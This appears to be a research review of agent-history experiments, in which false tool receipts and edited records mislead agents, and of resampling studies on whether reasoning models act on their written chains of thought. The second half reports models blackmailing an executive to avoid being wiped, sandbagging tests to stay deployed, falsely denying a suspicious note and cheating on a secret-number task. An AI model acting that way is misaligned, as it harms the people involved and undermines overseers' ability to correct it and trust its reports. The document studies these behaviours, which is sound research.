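Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that this check isn't enough. They saved 24 states in AgentCE-Bench, set its tools to fail at random, and used a fixed script in place of a language model. Restored copies with identical data still diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The program uses a stream of random numbers to determine whether a tool fails, and the saved data didn't include the position in that stream, so every copy restarted the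 stream instead of continuing from where the original run was. When the researchers saved the position too, the copies matched the original run in all 24 states.

Five copies of the same state always matched, so comparing them only with each other would have missed the problem. The final scores were also the same every time, because the script retried failed calls until they worked. The divergence showed up only in a step-by-step comparison with an uninterrupted run.

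Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues made that comparison before their experiments. To pass, five copies and one uninterrupted run had to end in the same state with the same score. All 200 test states from AgentCE-Bench and all 20 from AppWorld passed.

### Four records of the same mistake

In AgentCE-Bench, an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and uses tools to find out what belongs in each empty square. The researchers took 319 states from about two-thirds of the way through a task, after an agent had entered a wrong value. In one, the agent had put item C1795 in row 2, column 4, where C4801 belongs.

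Replacing that mistake with a correct entry would show the model the right value and also show that the work on that square was finished. To separate the two, the researchers left the wrong value in the grid and gave the model one of four records.

| Record | What the model sees | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | The agent enters C1795, and the receipt accepts it | 50.1% |
| Neutral note | The same, followed by a message with no information about the task | 50.6% |
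| Truthful note | The same, followed by a message that identifies the mistake, gives C4801 as the right value and warns that C1795 is still in the grid | 65.8% |
| Falsified action | The agent enters C4801, and the receipt accepts it | 43.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every combination of state and record, for a total of 2,552 runs of up to 24 steps. Recovery is the share of the next three squares in need of work that had the right value when the run ended. The square with the mistake was usually one of these three.

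The neutral note controls for the effects of adding a message, whatever it says. An added message makes the record longer, adds a user turn and is the last thing the model reads before it continues. Any of these could change the model's behavior. The researchers gave the neutral note the same position and role as the truthful one and padded it with repetitions of the letter "a" to the same number of tokens. Subtracting the neutral note's recovery rate from the truthful note's leaves 15.2 percentage points (interval 12.5 to 18.0) for the content of the truthful note.

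In this experiment, the neutral note made no detectable difference by itself. But on AppWorld a similar note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 6.7 points, so experimenters can't assume a neutral note has no effect.

Further runs tested parts of the truthful note separately. A note with only the right value raised recovery by 11.7 points over the unedited record, compared with 16.5 for the full note. A note that identified the mistake without giving the right value raised recovery by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit therefore came from the right value, which software that manages an agent's history often won't have.

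### Why copying can't explain the loss

The falsified action lowered recovery by 6.4 points (interval 4.0 to 8.9) compared with the unedited record, even though it showed the model the right value, C4801. A model that simply copied what it saw would enter C4801 again and repair the grid, while with the unedited record it would enter C1795 again. If the model were copying, recovery should therefore have been higher with the falsified record.

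In *Feedback That Backfires*, copying does matter for the models that repeated failed tool calls. But those models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and the result mainly concerns the probability of the next action, not how well the model completed a task.

Another explanation is that the model uses the record as a list of finished work and doesn't go back to a square marked as done. This fits only part of the result, because just 2.3 of the 6.4 points lost came from the falsified square. The researchers have no explanation for the 4.1 points lost on the other squares. The truthful note's effect was more local, with 11.6 of its 15.2 points coming from the square it named.

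A follow-up experiment tested the explanation on squares whose answers appeared in none of the records. The researchers picked two other squares in each grid, falsified the record of one or neither, and separately repaired one or neither in the grid itself. Repairing a square helped the rest of the grid by 4.6 points more when the record already showed that square as correct than when the false entry was about the other one. This suggests that agreement between record and world matters even for squares whose answers the agent could not copy from the records.

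The evidence from the follow-up is weak, though. Nearly all of the effect came from one of the two squares, usually the one that comes later in the solution (8.6 points, versus 0.6 for the other), so the square's position might explain the effect. The planned analysis also did not run, because 252 of the 4,320 planned runs were missing. The researchers chose which runs to include after data collection had stopped, although the original selection rule, applied to the complete sets of runs, gives almost the same figure.

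The main comparison has a different weakness. The gap between the two edits is

(65.8 − 50.6) − (43.7 − 50.1) = 21.6 points,

but the edits differ in more than truth. The truthful note comes from the user, while the falsified entry appears as the agent's own action. Chen and colleagues found that models treat the same claim differently depending on its source. The note also tells the model that work remains, and the falsified entry implies that it doesn't. A false note and a truthful rewriting of the original action would be needed to separate these differences.

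The step limit is a smaller concern. Models used all 24 steps in 80% of runs with the falsified action and 60% of runs with the truthful note, so the limit cut off the falsified-action runs more often. But it didn't create the gap, which was already 26.2 points after six steps, when more than 92% of the runs with each record were still going.

### Two receipts and two databases

The second experiment varies the world as well as the record. GPT-5.5 worked on AppWorld tasks until it first successfully changed an app's data, for example by creating an email draft, with the task still unfinished. The researchers then stopped it and made two independent changes.

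The researchers either kept the app's own success receipt, such as a message that it had created the draft, or replaced it with the error "The operation did not take effect; no application data was changed." Separately, they set the database to its state before or after the change. Each database state makes one receipt true and the other false. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued twice from all four combinations in 65 task families, for a total of 1,040 runs.

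| Tasks completed | Success receipt | Failure receipt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change absent from the database | 28.5% | 45.4% | −16.9 |
| Change present in the database | 48.9% | 38.5% | +10.4 |

Success receipts would seem to harm agents if an experimenter tested only with the change absent, and to help them if the experimenter tested only with it present. These opposite effects nearly cancel when averaged over both databases, and the resulting −3.3 points would wrongly suggest that receipts hardly matter.

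The interaction measures how much the receipt's effect depends on the database:

(48.9 − 38.5) − (28.5 − 45.4) = 27.3 points,

with a 97.5% interval from 14.2 to 41.5. The agents did about equally well whenever the receipt was true (45.4% and 48.9%) and worse whenever it was false.

Agents given a failure receipt did worse when the change was already in the database than when it was missing, partly because they made the change again. In 40 of the task families, the original change had added a row to the database. Claude Sonnet 5 added an identical second row in 51% of its runs with the false failure receipt, compared with 4% with the true success receipt. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 19% and 11%, a difference that could be due to chance.

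When the agents had a success receipt but the change was missing, they repeated the request in 53% of runs, compared with 10% when the change was present. So they must often have discovered that it was missing, despite the receipt. The receipt had no detectable effect on how often GPT-5.5 repeated the request, yet GPT-5.5 had the larger interaction of the two models. Repeated requests therefore probably explain little of its result.

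### How far the result extends

The researchers ran six more models from the same saved states. The table shows, in percentage points, the effect of replacing a failure receipt with a success receipt.

| Model | Change absent | Change present | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −41.5 | +18.5 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −43.8 | +16.2 | 60.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | −28.6 | +15.1 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | −26.2 | +13.1 | 39.2 |
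| GPT-5 mini | −14.6 | +9.2 | 23.8 |
| GPT-5 | −10.0 | +5.4 | 15.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −7.7 | +7.7 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +1.5 | +3.1 | 1.5 |

The interaction is clearly positive for seven of the eight models at the 95% level and for six at the 97.5% level. The exception at the 95% level, GPT-4o mini, repeated the original request in more than half of its runs in every combination, so it may have made little use of the receipt. The size of the interaction doesn't rank the models by how easily they are misled, because task difficulty varied between models. Claude Sonnet 5 completed at most 28.5% of the tasks in any combination, while Grok 4.6 completed over 90% in two, and rates that low or high leave less room for a difference to appear.

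The receipts differ in content as well as truth. Only the failure receipt mentions the state of the data, and a success receipt sometimes includes an identifier that later steps need. These details could explain part of the interaction, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with receipts that differ only in whether they report success or failure.

Every model except GPT-5.5 was also continuing a history that another model had written, and models can respond differently to unfamiliar text. GPT-5.5 continued its own history and still had an interaction of 39.2 points, so the effect doesn't require a change of model. However, every run was disturbed to some extent, because the researchers couldn't restore the variables in the agent's Python session and had to tell each model that it was starting a new session.

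The registered analysis script never ran on this experiment either. It needed a file that the data-collection software couldn't produce, so the researchers wrote new code for the same plan. A second, independently written version agreed on all 16 comparisons, and rerunning the agents' recorded commands reproduced all 1,040 outcomes. This departure matters less than the one in the follow-up on AgentCE-Bench, because the plan and the data were complete.

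The result is weaker on AgentCE-Bench, where the researchers tested every combination of a true or falsified action record and a wrong or repaired grid in the same 319 states. Falsifying the record lowered recovery by 5.5 points when the grid was still wrong. When the grid was repaired, the drop was 1.6 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects was 3.9 points (interval 0.6 to 7.2) and was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

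### The total cost of a mistake

Editing the record while holding the world fixed shows what the text does, given that the damage has already occurred. To measure the mistake's overall harm, an experimenter has to go back to a point before the mistake, so that both the record and the world change.

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes close to dividing the total effect between the agent's history and its world. Agents tried to fix a series of related bugs in the same program, 304 bugs in all. For each bug, they started from code with the correct earlier fixes, code with their own earlier fixes, or code with their own fixes plus the transcript of how they had made them. Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, they solved 58.9% of the bugs with the correct fixes, 36.5% with their own fixes, and 36.9% with their own fixes and the transcript. Adding the transcript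 made almost no difference, so nearly all of the loss came from the code.

The comparison also rules out the explanation that later bugs are harder. Starting from correct code, GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% of first bugs and 75.9% of third bugs. Starting from its own code, it solved 62.5% of first bugs but only 28.2% of third bugs.

With the simplest way of managing context, agents starting from their own code failed to fix 663 later bugs. They had fixed 318 of these when starting from correct code, and the researchers attribute those 318 failures to the agents' earlier fixes. Some of the 318 must be due to chance, because an agent that tries the same bug twice from the same code won't always get the same result.

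In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) control for this kind of luck. They restore an agent to the moment before a suspected mistake, replace that action and let the agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's original action, then subtract its success rate. Like the neutral note, this placebo removes the effect of the intervention procedure itself, including the agent's chance of succeeding on a second try. They tested how well 13 models chose replacement actions, using 62 failures selected because agents seldom recovered from them unaided. The best model raised success by 51.3 points over the placebo.

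The transcripts in ChainSWE truthfully described what the agent had done to the code and concerned an earlier bug, which may explain why they had a small effect while the receipts in AppWorld had a large one. A truthful record of the current task can help more. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points, froze its code, and had another agent take over with or without the full record. The record raised the share of solved tasks by 6.1, 6.6 and 14.9 percentage points for three successor models. It also cut the median number of actions and tool replies by more than half, because the successors no longer had to rediscover what the first agent had tried.

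### When the contradiction is in plain view

An AppWorld agent with a false receipt has to query the database to discover the error. *Claim Laundering* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the evidence is already in the input. It studied decision models, which are fast models that choose among listed options without writing anything first. In one example, the goal is to turn on Wi-Fi. The record shows that the agent tapped the switch and reported success, but the current screen shows that Wi-Fi is off. The model gave a probability of 0.65 to stopping there.

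The researchers varied the screen, the logged action and the claim of success separately. A screen showing that the step had worked typically made Jev, a commercial decision model, 1.8 times as likely to declare a phone task complete. Logging the action without changing the screen made that declaration 10 times as likely, and adding a false claim of success multiplied the probability by another 2.6. In all 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of task, some part of the record had a larger average effect than the observation. After a failed step with a false claim of success, the models went ahead in 53% to 100% of cases.

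These are mostly single decisions by models that can't investigate further, so the rates don't apply to agents like those in AppWorld, which often noticed a missing change. But the decisions show that a model can follow its record even when it doesn't have to look anything up.

Such conflicts can also arise without an experimenter's tampering. The researchers gave a language model the phone screen from before and after steps that had failed, and asked it to summarize each step. In 78 of 200 summaries, it reported that the step had worked.

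Agent software routinely replaces a long history with a short summary. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) compared continuations with and without this compression on AppWorld. Most compressions caused a little extra work, and severe harm was concentrated at a few points. The average effect of compression would therefore be a poor guide to whether a particular compression is safe.

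One way to avoid a false record is to undo the mistake in both the agent's history and its world. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes software that lets an agent return its context and files to the same earlier checkpoint, with a short note on what it learned from the failed attempt. This works only for changes the software can reverse. If an agent has already emailed a customer, deleting the line about the email from its context leaves it likely to send the email again.

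## Whether a reasoning model acts on the reasons it writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. Researchers call this text a chain of thought and call one complete example a trace. As the model writes, it takes the trace so far as input, so each sentence becomes an observation that can influence everything after it.

A model's written reasoning often seems to explain what it does. In a 2025 test scenario by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, a company uses a model as an email assistant called Alex. Alex reads that Kyle Johnson, the new chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m., and that Kyle is having an affair. Some models write sentences such as "My primary goal is survival" and then threaten to expose the affair. The sentence may not have caused the threat, because the emails and the model's earlier reasoning could have produced both. In that case, the model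 would have made the threat even if it hadn't written the sentence.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) presents ways to tell these possibilities apart. In one experiment, a small model decided whether to interview job applicants. It rejected the applicant in 99% of traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no", but writing that sentence had almost no effect because the reasoning before it had already made rejection nearly certain. A remark that the question was only whether to interview the applicant had a larger effect, raising the chance of an invitation by up to 7.5 percentage points.

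### Continuing from the same point

The researchers measure a sentence's effect by resampling, which means cutting the trace at a chosen point and having the model write many new continuations from there. They resample from just before the sentence and from just after it, then compare how often each set of continuations ends in the action.

Let h be the prompt and all the text before the sentence, S the sentence and A the final action. Then

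P(A | h, do(S = s)) = P(A | h, S = s).

This is Schulte and Poupart's equation for an agent's actions, applied to a sentence. It holds here because the model recalculates its internal activity from the text so far, so it has no separate memory that could influence both the sentence and the action. Once h is fixed, only the model's random draws determine which sentence comes next, just as a coin flip can determine which treatment a subject gets in an experiment.

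The comparison is possible only for sentences that the model sometimes, but not always, writes at that point. If it always writes the same sentence, there are no cases without that sentence to compare against.

Macar and colleagues define a sentence's importance as

D_KL[p(A | sentence replaced) ‖ p(A | sentence kept)].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is 0 when they are identical. With only two outcomes and a blackmail rate that starts at 50%, a rise to 52% gives a divergence of about 0.0008, a rise to 54% gives 0.003, and a rise to 90% gives 0.37.

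A new continuation may begin with a paraphrase of the old sentence, so the researchers count only replacements with a different meaning. A separate program converts the old and new sentences into lists of numbers and calculates how similar the lists are. A replacement counts if this similarity is below the median.

### Ideas that come back

Replacing a sentence once often fails to remove the idea, because the model writes it again a few sentences later. Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of runs that contain an idea and 10% of runs that don't, and that it writes the idea again in 80% of continuations after the sentence is replaced. The blackmail rate after one replacement is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%. The measured drop is only 16 points, even though the idea makes a difference of 80 points.

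Macar and colleagues therefore keep removing the idea until it stops reappearing. They resample from the target sentence and search the new text for the closest match. If the match is similar enough, they keep the text before it, resample from there and search again. The idea's resilience is the number of rounds it survives.

They also calculate a second version of importance, using only continuations in which the idea never reappears. This solves the problem of returning ideas, but the selected runs may differ from the others in more than the missing idea, because whether an idea reappears depends on how the rest of the run goes. For example, blackmail plans will seldom reappear in a run that turns early toward a polite farewell.

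### Self-preservation in the blackmail traces

The researchers tested four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. For each model, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage or making a plan.

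After a single removal, every type of sentence seemed about equally important. Differences appeared when the researchers required that the removed idea not reappear. Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds of removal, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Two batches of 100 continuations from the same point would typically differ by about 0.01 by chance, so an effect this small for any one sentence can't be distinguished from zero. Inserting self-preservation statements into traces also barely changed the blackmail rate.

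Sentences that made plans, such as one proposing to email Kyle to make clear that the affair would come out, mattered more than sentences about self-preservation. The selection problem probably inflates this result, since runs in which the model never writes a plan to threaten Kyle will rarely contain a threat. If runs that never mention survival also tend to contain fewer threats, the same bias should have made self-preservation look more important than it was. The near-zero result for self-preservation is therefore more reliable than the result for plans.

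The result concerns only the sentences the model writes, though, and a motive can affect behavior without being written down. When the researchers remove "My primary goal is survival", the emails about the wipe remain in the model's context, and the model may react to them directly. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that it may not reflect what happens inside the model.

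Research on another model shows that blackmail can have an internal cause. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotions such as desperation. Artificially strengthening these patterns changed how often the model committed blackmail. IT Brief Australia reports that an earlier, unreleased version blackmailed the executive 22% of the time in similar scenarios, and that the "desperate" pattern raised this rate while the "calm" pattern lowered it.

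### When the written reason does matter

To test a motive and not just a sentence, an experimenter can change the situation that would give rise to the motive. *Why did my model do that* (Singh, Kroiz et al., 2026) combined this with resampling. DeepSeek-R1 took a math test and found a note from a "previous instance" of itself. In the note, the instance said it had made the test too easy so that nobody could properly assess the models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked afterward whether it had noticed anything suspicious, R1 said no in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing employee instead, the figure fell to 7.4%.

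R1 often argued in its traces that it was the same model as the previous instance and should therefore stand by that instance's decision. Repeatedly resampling to keep out sentences about the note's source significantly reduced the false denials. Unlike in the blackmail traces, both the situation and the written reason affected the behavior.

Changing the situation can also have effects the experimenter didn't intend. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to find a secret number and could cheat by opening the file that contained it. Presenting the test as a casual game lowered cheating from 76.8% to 56.5%. But the traces showed that the model now sometimes treated the task as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating and made the drop smaller than it would otherwise have been.

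Conclusions about why a model acts can depend on which changes researchers test, as a disagreement about OpenAI's o3 shows. R1 and o3 sometimes failed a math test on purpose after reading that a high score would prevent their deployment. Singh and colleagues made two sets of changes to clarify that the user didn't want the models to do this, and the deliberate failures largely disappeared. They concluded that confusion fully explained the behavior. A researcher from an earlier study of o3 replied that, across many versions of the prompt, o3 failed on purpose when a high score threatened its deployment or its knowledge, but not when it had unrelated consequences. Singh and colleagues then withdrew the word "fully" for o3, but maintained that the effect of their changes was evidence of confusion.

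### Plausible and foreign sentences

Earlier studies often tested written reasoning by inserting sentences the researchers had composed. Macar and colleagues compared this method with resampling by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model or a different run of the same model. For the resampled sentences, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

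The first three kinds had little effect on the blackmail rate. Sentences the model had produced at that same point changed it much more, and some eliminated blackmail. A second scenario, which measured whistleblowing, gave similar results.

The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each inserted sentence with the 128 after it. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

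| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan changed | Math problems: no effect | Math problems: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 24.5% | 64.7% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Same model, same point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

The model ignored foreign sentences more often in the blackmail scenario, but this can't explain the whole difference in outcomes, because its immediate plan changed almost as often whatever the sentence's source. Some of those changes were in the wrong direction. In one trace, after a handwritten question about whether this was really the right approach, the model moved on to using Kyle's affair to have him removed. In the math problems, handwritten sentences had more immediate influence than resampled ones.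 Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues give two reasons a model might disregard an inserted sentence, "not me" and "not relevant". The results in the table fit the second better. Sentences from a different run of the same model have the right style but the wrong context, and the model ignored them about as often as handwritten ones. Models also seem poor at recognizing tampering. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that models detected edits to reasoning only modestly well, and about equally well whether the reasoning was their own or another model's. Even this may overstate their ability, since *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes that models tend to answer yes when asked whether they detected a change. However, models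 can resist inserted text without reporting the insertion, so these results don't rule out "not me".

An experimenter's intervention should not depend on what the agent was about to do anyway, but the agent may ignore or correct an inserted sentence that is too unlike its own. Resampling largely solves this problem, because chance selects among sentences that all fit the context.

The difficulty returns when an experimenter selects sentences by meaning. Setting the next sentence to "doubt" is not a well-defined intervention unless the exact words are specified, because doubtful sentences differ in what else they say. In one trace, the model was considering whether Kyle's lover might have his passcode, and a resampled sentence dismissed the idea as speculative. The model then turned to warning the board about business risks. The resampled sentence expressed doubt but also rejected a specific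 plan, which a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" does not. The stronger effect of resampled sentences may therefore come partly from their content, not just their plausibility.

In a further test, an AI agent used the model's token probabilities to choose sentences to insert that would be likely continuations, but these still had less effect than resampled ones. To isolate the effect of doubt, an experimenter could compare doubtful and confident sentences about the same plan, all sampled from the same point.

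### Borrowed reasoning and small edits

Inserted text can have a large effect if there is enough of it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model assigned a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt. The model had to choose immediately after the borrowed text, so it could not write a correction, whereas in the blackmail experiments it could keep reasoning after the inserted sentence.

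Small edits to finished reasoning often do little to change a model's action, even when the model must act at once. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers edited an agent's trace to change a stated fact about a log file that determined whether the agent should move it. In one version of the task, the edit made the command to move the file about 67 times as likely for one model and 4.5 times as likely for another. Yet across all the comparisons, only one edit changed whether the agent's preferred command moved the file. The edited trace still contained the plan the model had written earlier, and replacing the whole trace had a much larger effect on the probabilities. A single edit can therefore greatly understate how much an action depends on the reasoning.

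Experiments on robots that write out their reasoning have produced conflicting results about whether the reasoning affects their actions. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026), corrupting a policy's instruction lowered its success rate, and supplying the reasoning that fit the correct instruction restored 47.8 percentage points. With a correct instruction, corrupting the reasoning lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) altered the reasoning of a robot policy called DeepThinkVLA and detected no effect on success, though the experiment could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The gripper's approach to its target changed by at most 1.3 millimeters.

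### Moving reasoning away from a hint

A model can also act on something it never mentions in its trace. If a multiple-choice question comes with the remark that a professor favors answer B, the model may choose B more often without mentioning the professor. The hint could influence the answer directly or by shaping the sentences the model writes before answering.

To separate these routes, Macar and colleagues started with 40 questions on which a hint toward a wrong answer had raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 points. For each question, they picked a trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the first sentence of this trace after the same question without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. They then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on through the whole trace. Because the prompt no longer contained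 the hint, the hint could affect the answer only through its effect on the copied sentences.

The hinted answer usually became more common gradually as the researchers added sentences. The word "Wait", which often marks a point where a model rechecks its work, also appeared 30% less often in traces written with a hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", in which many small choices lean the same way. They see it as a genuine but biased process, not simply a justification invented for an answer already chosen.

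The rising curve alone is weak evidence about the hint, because every trace in the experiment had ended in the hinted answer. Even without a hint, the model chose that answer about 30% of the time, and reasoning from one of those unhinted runs would probably also lead a new run toward the same answer.

*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a 2026 follow-up, supports this concern. Two smaller models received the same hinted traces, and then traces in which the original model had reached the correct answer without a hint.

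| Model that continued the reasoning | Chose the hinted answer, before → after hinted reasoning | Chose the correct answer, before → after correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.6% → 92.5% | 33.4% → 90.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.9% → 77.1% | 36.4% → 84.1% |

Both models followed reasoning toward whichever answer it supported. When Qwen3-1.7B resisted the reasoning, it mostly kept the answer it already favored. On seven questions where it almost never chose the hinted answer unaided, it chose that answer only about 15% of the time after hinted reasoning. On six where it seldom chose the correct answer unaided, it chose that answer only about 23% of the time after correct reasoning. Its resistance therefore doesn't show that it detected a bias. The follow-up also found that the 47 entries in the original data contained only 38 different questions.

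To measure the hint's effect on the reasoning, an experimenter could transplant randomly chosen traces written with and without the hint, regardless of the answers they reached. The difference between the two groups would then not be due to how the traces were selected.

### Newer models and unwritten reasoning

Resampling has had mixed success on newer models. Singh and colleagues briefly tried it on Kimi K2.5, which sometimes reported a client's misconduct to investors, but didn't find promising results. It was more useful in the secret-number task. Kimi K2 Thinking often first mentioned cheating near the end of its opening trace, and that mention almost perfectly predicted whether it would cheat. But an analyst looking for the reason just before the act would have looked too late in the trace, because the runs had already divided into two groups within the first few paragraphs. In one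 group the chance of cheating was about 80% throughout, and in the other it quickly became low. Kimi K2.5 cheated in 6 of 99 runs, but when the researchers continued from the first paragraph of one cheating run, it cheated in 25 of 29 continuations.

Resampling also needs a behavior that occurs in some runs and not in others. In a small 2026 repeat of the blackmail scenario, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that every model's reasoning rejected blackmail, and calls for harder and less public tests. Resampling takes a lot of compute, too. At 100 continuations per sentence, a 50-sentence trace needs 5,000 continuations, before any repeated removals. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also argues that resampling doesn't reveal which earlier sentence led to which later one. Its method hides individual sentences and measures how the probability of each later one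 changes. This takes less compute, but the model is given text with gaps, which it might never have produced itself.

A more basic limit is that some of a model's reasoning may never appear in the text. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity often predicted whether it would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Altering that activity reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and test, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that such early commitment depends on difficulty. On easy factual questions, a model's internal activity revealed its final answer long before the text did. On hard science questions, the answer emerged more gradually, which suggests that the written steps contributed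 to it.

If a sentence only reports a decision that the model will make anyway, resampling can still correctly measure the sentence's importance as near zero. But it can't identify the unwritten cause of the decision.

Models can do a limited amount of reasoning without writing it down. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models filler text unrelated to the question, such as a fixed list of animal names, before they answered. This raised accuracy on simple synthetic tasks by up to 13 points. *Think Fast* (2026) estimates that, without written reasoning, the best models it tested have a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person a little over three minutes. That task length has doubled about every 373 days. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra handles elementary steps internally and writes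 out only the crucial ones.

Outside researchers often can't see the original reasoning of the newest closed models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI provides only summaries, and some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. Researchers can't use a summary for resampling, because continuing from it would mean inserting text the model didn't write at that point in its reasoning.
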